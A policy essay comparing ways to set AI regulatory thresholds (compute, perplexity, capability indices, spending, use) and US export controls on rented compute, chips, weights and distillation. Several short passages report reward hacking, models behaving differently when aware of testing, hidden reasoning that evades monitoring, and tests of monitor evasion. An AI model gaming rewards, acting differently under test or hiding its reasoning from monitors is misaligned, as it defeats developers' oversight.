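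A regulator could avoid disputes by applying the same factor to everyone. But if the factor grew sixfold a year, this would be equivalent to dividing the raw threshold by six each year. It would treat efficient and inefficient developers alike, and it would cover more and more small developers.

Measuring a separate factor for each developer would be more accurate. The developer could train small models with its current methods and with those of 2023, then compare how much compute each set of methods needed to reach the same performance. However, some innovations save far more compute in large models than in small ones, so the small-scale result might be misleading. A company's current methods are also among its most valuable secrets, so outsiders would struggle to check the figure. The developer would also have a reason to understate it.

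### Perplexity

A developer can avoid estimating an efficiency factor by measuring how well the pre-trained model predicts text it hasn't seen. The average error is the loss, and perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p) over all N tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is 0.80 and the perplexity is 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, but nobody knows how low the loss on real text can go.

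In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this measure to set common limits on AI development. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he gives the loss on the company's own code as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

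The main argument for perplexity is that a fall in it can be a sign that a model may have new abilities, including ones testers haven't thought to test for. Perplexity also hasn't levelled off as benchmark scores do, and developers know a model's perplexity before reinforcement learning begins.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross it until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to current tools that read a model's written reasoning. Eight days later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would use perplexity alongside other evaluations and base the conditions for passing the first threshold on how well people can monitor the models. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief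 Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone or who would verify it.

Comparing the perplexity of different companies' models is difficult because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a document into 100 tokens with a loss of 0.8 each, and another divides it into 80 tokens with a loss of 1.0 each. Both have a total loss of 80, so they predict the document equally well, but their perplexities are 2.2 and 2.7. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, but regulators would still have to choose which text to use, and a model trained mostly on code will do best on code.

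Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they have no access to the internal code on which the company measured them (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). A regulator could keep its own secret test text and run every company's pre-trained model on it, but it would need access to models that companies rarely release.

### Anthropic's reply

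Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table shows figures from his post, as 机器之心 reported them. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so losses are comparable only within a company.

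| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

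Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. A developer could change how it ends pre-training, add other training objectives, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. Each could raise the measured loss without making the final product worse, and customers don't pay for a low loss. But a company could score badly on a broad capability index only by selling a weaker product or by misreporting its results, which an auditor might discover. Heim and Koessler worried that developers could lower benchmark scores without giving up much capability. That is harder with hundreds of benchmarks than with one, particularly if outsiders run them.

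Kaplan also objects that a limit on pre-training could make AI less safe by pushing companies towards smaller pre-trained models with more intensive reinforcement learning. A mistake in how that training rewards a model can teach it to pursue a high score instead of doing what its developers want. He cites automated tests of four recent Claude models, in which scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the most capable. This is weak evidence because there are only four models and the most capable was also the most aware of being tested. He concedes that models with stronger pre-training can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

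The history of OpenAI's models supports both sides. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. A limit based on loss would have missed nearly all of that progress. Loss has fallen quickly again since GPT-5.3, accompanied by the recent advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. But the evaluation group METR found that while OpenAI's loss has been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, the capability index has not accelerated as much. A regulator therefore can't use a fixed rate to convert loss into capability.

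The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning makes models far more capable without improving perplexity, and Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. I think Kaplan is right to use it that way, because a low loss is a good reason to examine a model, but a model shouldn't be exempted just because its loss is high.

### Measuring the developer

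Kaplan says compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But he thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one training run. Suppose a company does twenty runs of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and uses what it learns from each run in the next. No run crosses the threshold, but together they use 10^27 FLOP.

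Rules could apply to companies instead of individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They suggest that annual spending on AI research and development could determine which companies the rules cover. Many risks depend on how a company operates, such as how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses unreleased ones. Company-level rules can address these risks directly, and they still apply when a company finds a cheaper way to train its next model.

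Spending is also relatively easy to verify because auditors already examine company accounts. A developer might understate its spending by reclassifying research as something else or receiving free computing from a partner, but accounting rules can limit both. However, spending only loosely tracks capability. A carmaker could spend billions on self-driving software and pose none of the risks the rules are meant to address, while a small laboratory could adapt a powerful open-weight model for very little money. Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold is better at finding the companies that reach a capability first than those that follow more cheaply.

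California's law already uses a measure of the developer, since it requires a published risk plan only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid the plan by moving its research into a subsidiary. But revenue is a better measure of whether a developer can afford to comply than of whether its model is capable. A start-up with billions from investors but no product could train a frontier model and face only the law's lighter duties. The revenue test also applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a company that hasn't is exempt regardless of its revenue.

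A newer idea is to measure the share of a company's research that AI does. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that in August Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and taking part in more than 90%. This measure could reveal that progress is accelerating before a new model exists. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) argues that it deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance. For now, it would make a poor legal threshold. The gap between the two figures shows how much the result depends on what counts as AI doing the research, and a company could change its result by deciding that a person "led" the work.

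### Measuring use

Rules can also depend on how many people use a model or how much computation it performs for them. The EU already considers user numbers when it decides whether to designate a model. These measures suit harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice from a popular chatbot. They are a poor guide to misuse by a few people, because a model could help one group build a weapon even if it had few other users.

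User numbers are known only after release, apart from forecasts. Inference volume has the same problem, and its meaning also changes as models become more efficient. Suppose a company generates a trillion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model:

10^12 tokens × 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP per day

That adds up to about 5 × 10^25 FLOP a year. If the company switches to an equally capable model with a tenth as many active parameters, its volume falls to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, although its customers receive the same service. Counting tokens instead would avoid this problem but would overstate the influence of models that write longer answers.

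Ansari assessed twenty ways regulators could monitor, verify or restrict the running of models. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use commercially, though that doesn't mean they are ready for use in law. They work against users with low or medium skills if the company hosting the model cooperates, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that hosts the model itself.

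Cloud companies could identify large inference customers, as some researchers have proposed for training. Ansari notes that this would be harder, because inference consists of huge numbers of small, often automated requests, while a training run is one long job for an identifiable customer. Inspecting individual requests would also intrude much more on privacy. A threshold on total volume is easier to check because it needs only billing records, but those records don't show what customers are doing.

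### How combinations work

Suppose a regulator uses compute as a first filter and then tests the models it selects. Developers release 1,000 models a year, of which 20 are dangerous. The filter selects 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the harmless ones. Capability tests then identify 90% of the dangerous models among those selected.

| | Models to test | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|
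| Test every model | 1,000 | 18 |
| Compute filter, then tests | 65 | 14 |
| Filter plus a separate route that finds half of the dangerous models it missed, then tests | 67, plus any harmless models the new route selects | 16 |

The filter saves 935 tests but misses four dangerous models. Better tests can't catch those four because the filter keeps them from being tested, so catching them requires a separate route into testing. That route might cover every model from a developer with high research spending, or let officials select a model after an outside researcher warns about it.

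Whether a rule joins its measures with "or" or "and" therefore matters as much as which measures it uses. The EU applies its strictest duties to a model that crosses the compute threshold *or* that the Commission designates, which reduces misses. California requires a risk plan only from companies above both the compute *and* the revenue threshold, which spares small companies but increases misses.

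Anthropic's proposals combine more measures. Kaplan would track loss, a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators based at each company would test models that the public can't use. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes legal principles from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under which companies would assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would then test models, and a regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous.

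Checks that start before training and cover unreleased models would deal with several of the problems above. But they depend on having enough skilled evaluators with the authority to report what they find. They would also be expensive for small developers, so the law would still need a threshold to decide who is covered. Anthropic's suggestion of 10^25 FLOP for large developers could work, provided officials can also designate models below it.

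### An open-weight model below every line

Suppose a small company with no revenue and little spending distils a capable model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, publishes its parameters and hosts nothing. Thresholds based on raw compute, revenue or research spending would not cover it. A threshold based on effective compute might, since a factor of 216 would bring the model to about 10^26 FLOP, but a threshold that low would also cover many other small developers.

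A threshold on use would miss people who run the model on their own machines. It could cover a company that hosts the model for others, though by then anyone could have a copy. Ansari adds that fine-tuning can remove restrictions built into a model, so only controls on the hosting service would probably keep working.

Capability tests offer the best chance of finding a dangerous open-weight model, because anyone can download and test it without the developer's permission. A regulator could test the most popular open-weight releases every month, whatever their training compute. If a test found dangerous capabilities, websites could stop distributing the model and defenders could prepare, but nobody could recall existing copies.

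Stopping the release would require testing the model first, so the law would have to cover every developer that publishes a model, including hobbyists and universities. A lighter alternative is to test only frontier models for the same abilities and use the time other developers usually take to catch up as warning time.

### The proposals compared

The table includes training compute for comparison. "With access" means that the developer has to let outsiders use the model or see its records.

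| Measure | Tracks capability? | Known before release? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to game? | Keeps its meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Yes, before training | In principle, with access | Fairly | No |
| Capability tests | Best, for the abilities tested | Yes, after training | Yes, with access | Only if outsiders run them | Only with regular new tests |
| Benchmark index | Well, on average | Yes, after training | Yes, with access | Fairly, if the questions are private | Fairly, if testers add benchmarks |
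| Effective compute | Better than raw compute | Yes, as an estimate | Hardly | No | Yes, if the factor is right |
| Perplexity | Only gains from pre-training | Yes, before reinforcement learning | Not yet across companies | No | Partly |
| Research spending | Loosely | Yes, before training | Yes, through audited accounts | Fairly | Partly |
| Revenue | Poorly | Yes, before training | Yes, through audited accounts | Fairly | Partly |
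| Users or inference volume | No, it measures exposure | No | Yes, for hosted models | Fairly | Users yes, operations no |

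## What could export controls measure instead of chip performance?

Export controls could count all the computing power a customer can use, including chips it rents abroad, instead of rating each chip. The United States began doing this in November 2026. The new limit makes it harder for Chinese companies to train frontier models or serve millions of users, but a company just below it could still run about 10,000 AI agents. Governments could also limit the number of chips sold, transfers of a model's weights (its trained parameters), or distillation. They could restrict particular buyers and uses, or check where chips are. None of these controls can stop someone from running a published model on chips they already own.

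| What the control limits | Developing a capability | Running a model at all | Running it at scale | What it misses once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power a customer can use | Yes, if it takes a large training run | No | Yes | Any use below the limit |
| Number of chips sold | Slows it | No | Yes | Use on chips already in the country |
| Transfers of weights | Only by making it harder to build on others' models | Yes, while the weights stay secret | Yes, while the weights stay secret | Everything |
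| Distillation | Slows developers who follow others | No | No | Copying from the published model |
| Buyers and uses | Yes, for buyers it identifies | Only if they can't get chips elsewhere | Yes, for buyers it identifies | Use on second-hand or uncontrolled chips |
| Location of chips | Slows it, by hindering smuggling | No | Slows it, by hindering smuggling | Use on chips that never moved |

### The limit on rented computing power

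In October 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips "for" Chinese companies, but it didn't say whether this covered chips those companies rented abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the biggest importers of American AI chips. The White House has said that Moonshot used GB300 servers in Thailand to train Kimi K3, according to an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

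The new rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' individual scores. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit works out as:

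12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

According to the National Law Review's conversions, a data centre could offer these companies 757 H100s or H200s, 333 B200s, or three racks of 72 GB300s before its suppliers needed a licence. An earlier rule from January 2025, which the government never enforced, would have let each customer buy more than twice as much every year without a licence.

BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, so an operator can't get around the limit by dividing its chips between two linked buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites whose networks let them share resources and workloads as a single whole. Two linked sites with 500 H100s each would be over the limit. A company might still be able to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. That would be little use for a large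 training run, but it could work for inference, where each request is independent.

Suppliers must also obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls each tenant. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a licence may be necessary even when the tenant isn't Chinese, if it is training models for a Chinese company.

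The controls also cover chips already abroad. When a data centre starts renting above the limit, BIS treats that as a transfer, although no chip moves. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing operators must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS will decide case by case.

The main exemption is for recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, videos and other content. The chips must be used for nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement. According to ChinaTalk, DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres linked to Chinese tenants in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a single company, probably TikTok's owner ByteDance. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power to recommend videos, but the same chips could also train a language model at night. To enforce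 the exemption, BIS would have to find out what runs on them.

An even larger gap is that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, the former White House official Chris McGuire predicts that Chinese companies will move their rentals from Johor to Northern Virginia until the government closes this gap.

### How much could the rule slow China down?

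ChinaTalk modelled the rule's effect in months of compute delay. If China reaches a given amount of computing power in June instead of March, the delay is three months. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, since frontier training needs large clusters. Rented chips make up about a fifth of China's total computing power but a third of this large-cluster total, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

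The result depends mostly on how much renting the rule stops. Each additional ten percentage points of rented computing power stopped delays China by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, stopping half of it would delay China by a little over five months. Exemptions, licences and hidden ownership could reduce the effect. The rented share of China's computing power is also uncertain. ChinaTalk put it at more than a third in April, and Hindustan Times cites an Institute for Progress estimate of nearly a quarter.

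The delay in capability would be shorter than the delay in compute under the institute's earlier conversion, in which each doubling of the compute gap adds 3.25 months to the American lead. If China lost all its rented clusters, its large-cluster total would fall by a third and the compute gap would grow 1.5-fold, or 0.58 doublings. That would add about two months to the lead.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a stricter policy that would also stop chip smuggling and end H200 licences for China. It estimates that this would double the gap between American and Chinese computing power in 2027, from 6-fold to 12-fold. By the same conversion, the American lead would grow by a little over three months.

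Some companies would lose far more time. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot, who says the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Moonshot depends heavily on foreign rentals, but Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek is already training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. The best Chinese model might therefore come from another company, with less delay than Moonshot's schedule suggests.

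### What a customer just below the limit could do

A company renting 757 H100s at October's price of $2.74 an hour each would pay about $18 million a year. The table assumes the chips reach 40% of peak speed in training and otherwise uses the same assumptions as the earlier military and surveillance estimates.

| Task | Result with 757 H100s |
|---|---|
| Adapt a 70-billion-parameter model with a billion tokens of text | 23 minutes |
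| Repeat DeepSeek-V3's final pre-training run | 5 months |
| Train a model with 10^25 FLOP | 13 months |
| Train a model with 10^26 FLOP | More than 10 years |
| Run planning agents on a 70-billion-parameter model | 10,700 agents at once |
| Check all of Pudong's cameras every ten seconds with a small model | Possible, with 590 H100s |
| Read every message sent by a billion people | Not possible, as it needs 5,100 H100s |

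The limit is therefore low enough to prevent frontier-scale training at a single rented site but far too high to affect most military planning or surveillance of selected people. McGuire makes a similar comparison and notes that frontier models take thousands of chips or more to train or run.

Aggregate TPP also has the same weakness as single-chip TPP, because it measures only arithmetic. On Epoch AI's inference index, one GB300 equals eight H200s. A customer who chose three GB300 racks would have the equivalent of 1,728 H200s for running agents, 2.3 times the capacity of a customer who chose 757 H200s. A limit based on the index would treat the two customers more equally, but BIS would first have to decide which workload matters.

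The limit also loosens as models improve. If efficiency triples each year, 757 H100s will be able to do as much two years from now as 6,800 can today. BIS could lower the limit to compensate, but a larger number of ordinary businesses would then need licences.

### Limits on the number of chips

A government can cap total sales to a country instead of the amount each customer uses. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on H200 exports, limits the computing power that China and Macau together may receive from a product to half of what US customers have received from it since it went on sale. If US customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could buy up to 500,000, about 660 times the number that a foreign data centre can now rent out without a licence.

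Such a cap keeps China behind the United States in purchases of that chip but doesn't set the size of the gap. Every H200 sold in the United States raises the limit, and China can add chips from other sources. Exporters must also show that sales to China won't delay American orders, but this requirement doesn't limit China any further.

The January 2025 rule instead set a fixed allocation for most countries. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default as 790 million TPP per country, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could receive up to twice as much if it gave the United States satisfactory security commitments. Fixed caps are easier to interpret but become outdated as inference gets cheaper. They also don't cover chips a country already owns, which in China's case may equal millions of H100s.

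Purchase applications show how much the number of chips matters. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have added about as much computing power as China's entire rented supply. A control based only on the H200's performance would treat these applications the same as a request for eight chips.

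### Controls on model weights

The most direct way for a government to stop someone from running a particular model is to control access to its weights. The January 2025 rule created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. BIS announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category.

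The 10^26-operation threshold is outdated, since it would not have covered most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. A capability test would be a better way to choose which weights to protect, but the developer would have to run it before sending the weights abroad.

4E091 also excluded open-weight models, which was sensible because a licence can't restrict a file that anyone can download. But this means a weight control protects a capability only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. The best open-weight models have recently been about two to six months behind closed ones, so the control would usually delay access by months. It could still be valuable for a model that others take longer to match, provided nobody steals the weights.

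The January 2026 H200 terms still include a narrower control on weights. Companies that rent out the licensed chips, and their customers, may not share weights trained on those chips with anyone not named in the licence application unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud customer from publishing a model trained on those H200s. BIS would struggle to enforce the condition because it can't tell from a model's weights which chips were used to train it.

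China may also restrict exports of AI technology. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a draft from October that would add 40 technologies to China's control list, many of them related to AI. Companies already have to register certain exports, such as licensing a listed technology to a foreign company. It isn't clear how the final rules will treat AI models. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, a Chinese limit on publishing weights could restrict worldwide access to capable models more than an American one.

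### Limits on distillation

Distillation limits protect a model's outputs. So far, AI companies have mostly imposed these limits themselves, by detecting suspicious customers and blocking their accounts. A government could support them by requiring companies to check who their large customers are, much as BIS now requires of data centres.

Small-scale copying would be hard to detect. DeepSeek's experiment with distilling R1 used 800,000 examples. If each example contained 5,000 tokens, generating them all at Claude Fable 5's output price of $50 per million tokens would cost $200,000. A developer who spread the requests over 1,000 accounts and 100 days would send only eight a day from each account. To find the campaign, the provider would have to notice that the accounts were connected.

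The companies' defences nevertheless seem to have had some effect. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, delayed GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. A person familiar with the project told Reuters that the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that such safeguards affect Chinese developers sooner than limits on rented chips do. Distilled data mainly helps with post-training, and so with updates to existing models, while rented chips matter most for the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

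If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation saves Chinese developers 6.5 months, stopping it would widen the American lead about twice as much as Rhodium's strict chip policy would. But that estimate is uncertain, and according to VOA, Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. Developers can also keep distilling open-weight models, which they can run unmonitored on their own machines, although this would help them catch up only with the best open-weight models and not with frontier closed models.

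### Controls on buyers and uses

A control on buyers and uses can apply to even one chip, so it suits small military systems better than a performance limit does. The H200 terms exclude military and intelligence users, whether they buy the chips or use them remotely, and applicants must list the customers from China and certain other countries who will rent the chips. In May 2025, BIS warned that training AI models for companies from arms-embargoed countries could be a sign of work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)).

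Controls on specific buyers work only if officials know who the buyer is and what it will do. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. BIS didn't add it to the Entity List, which restricts sales to named organisations, until late November 2026. A listed buyer can also resume buying through a new company.

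Public weights weaken these controls further. A military laboratory can download a civilian company's model and run it on chips the company bought legally, so the laboratory never has to apply for anything. Restrictions on buyers therefore work best for large, conspicuous purchases and for buyers who need a continuing supply of new hardware.

### Chips that report their location

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 taxonomy of controls built into chips, includes chips that can report their location. One way to check a location is to measure how quickly a chip answers. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

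maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × response time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method depends on keeping the chip's key secret, since someone who extracted it could answer from another machine.

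Location checks would help most with smuggling. The November rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to reduce smuggling, but McGuire expects smugglers to move to countries the rule doesn't cover. A check on the chip itself would work in any country. If a chip stopped responding, or responded from too far away, officials would know where to start an investigation.

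Location checks can't identify who is using a chip. A machine in Johor would correctly register as being in Johor even while engineers in Beijing trained a model on it. Limits on rented computing deal with that separate problem. Location checks also don't cover Huawei's chips, and they would cover Nvidia chips already in use only if those chips had the necessary features and their owners cooperated.

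### Objections from industry and importing countries

BIS may not have the legal power to control rented computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules. BIS also supported a bill to give it this power, but Congress hasn't passed it. BIS replies that the new control is a logical extension of existing ones, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That argument is stronger for new shipments, which are exports, than for chips that stay in the same building and are rented to a new customer.

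Lawyers also object to how BIS interprets its older rule. BIS now says that since 2023 companies have needed a licence to export chips to a data centre if Chinese customers use more than half of its computing power, and it advises companies that broke this rule to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deals contestable. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have a reasonable complaint, but it concerns penalties for past conduct, not whether the new limit is a good measure.

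The rule also favours American competitors in the five countries that now need licences. A Malaysian cloud company's supplier needs a licence, while an American company building nearby is exempt if its supplier files monthly reports. The rule is already affecting financing, with banks reconsidering loans to the Singapore company Aolani Cloud, which planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times.

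Supporters of the rule reply that these countries have been major routes to China. McGuire says the four in Southeast Asia were all among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. BIS will also consider how well each country enforces its own export controls, according to the National Law Review (2026). The week before BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA. If other countries collected similar records and shared them, the United States would have less reason to require a licence for every shipment.

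Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls will speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. The economist Haishi Li says in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) that Chinese chipmakers now have their whole home market to themselves. But the consultant Paul Triolo points out in the same report that those chipmakers already can't keep up with demand, so more customers won't immediately lead to more chips.

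Rhodium Group's scenarios help test the objection. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than China in 2030. The looser policy would let Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers.

| | China struggles to make more chips | China succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

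Strict enforcement leaves a larger gap in both columns. Even if it were the only reason China succeeded in producing its own chips, the gap would be 5-fold, the same as under the looser policy with weak Chinese production. But in that case the United States would have gained nothing by 2030, and China would be better placed to close the gap afterwards because it would no longer depend on American chips.
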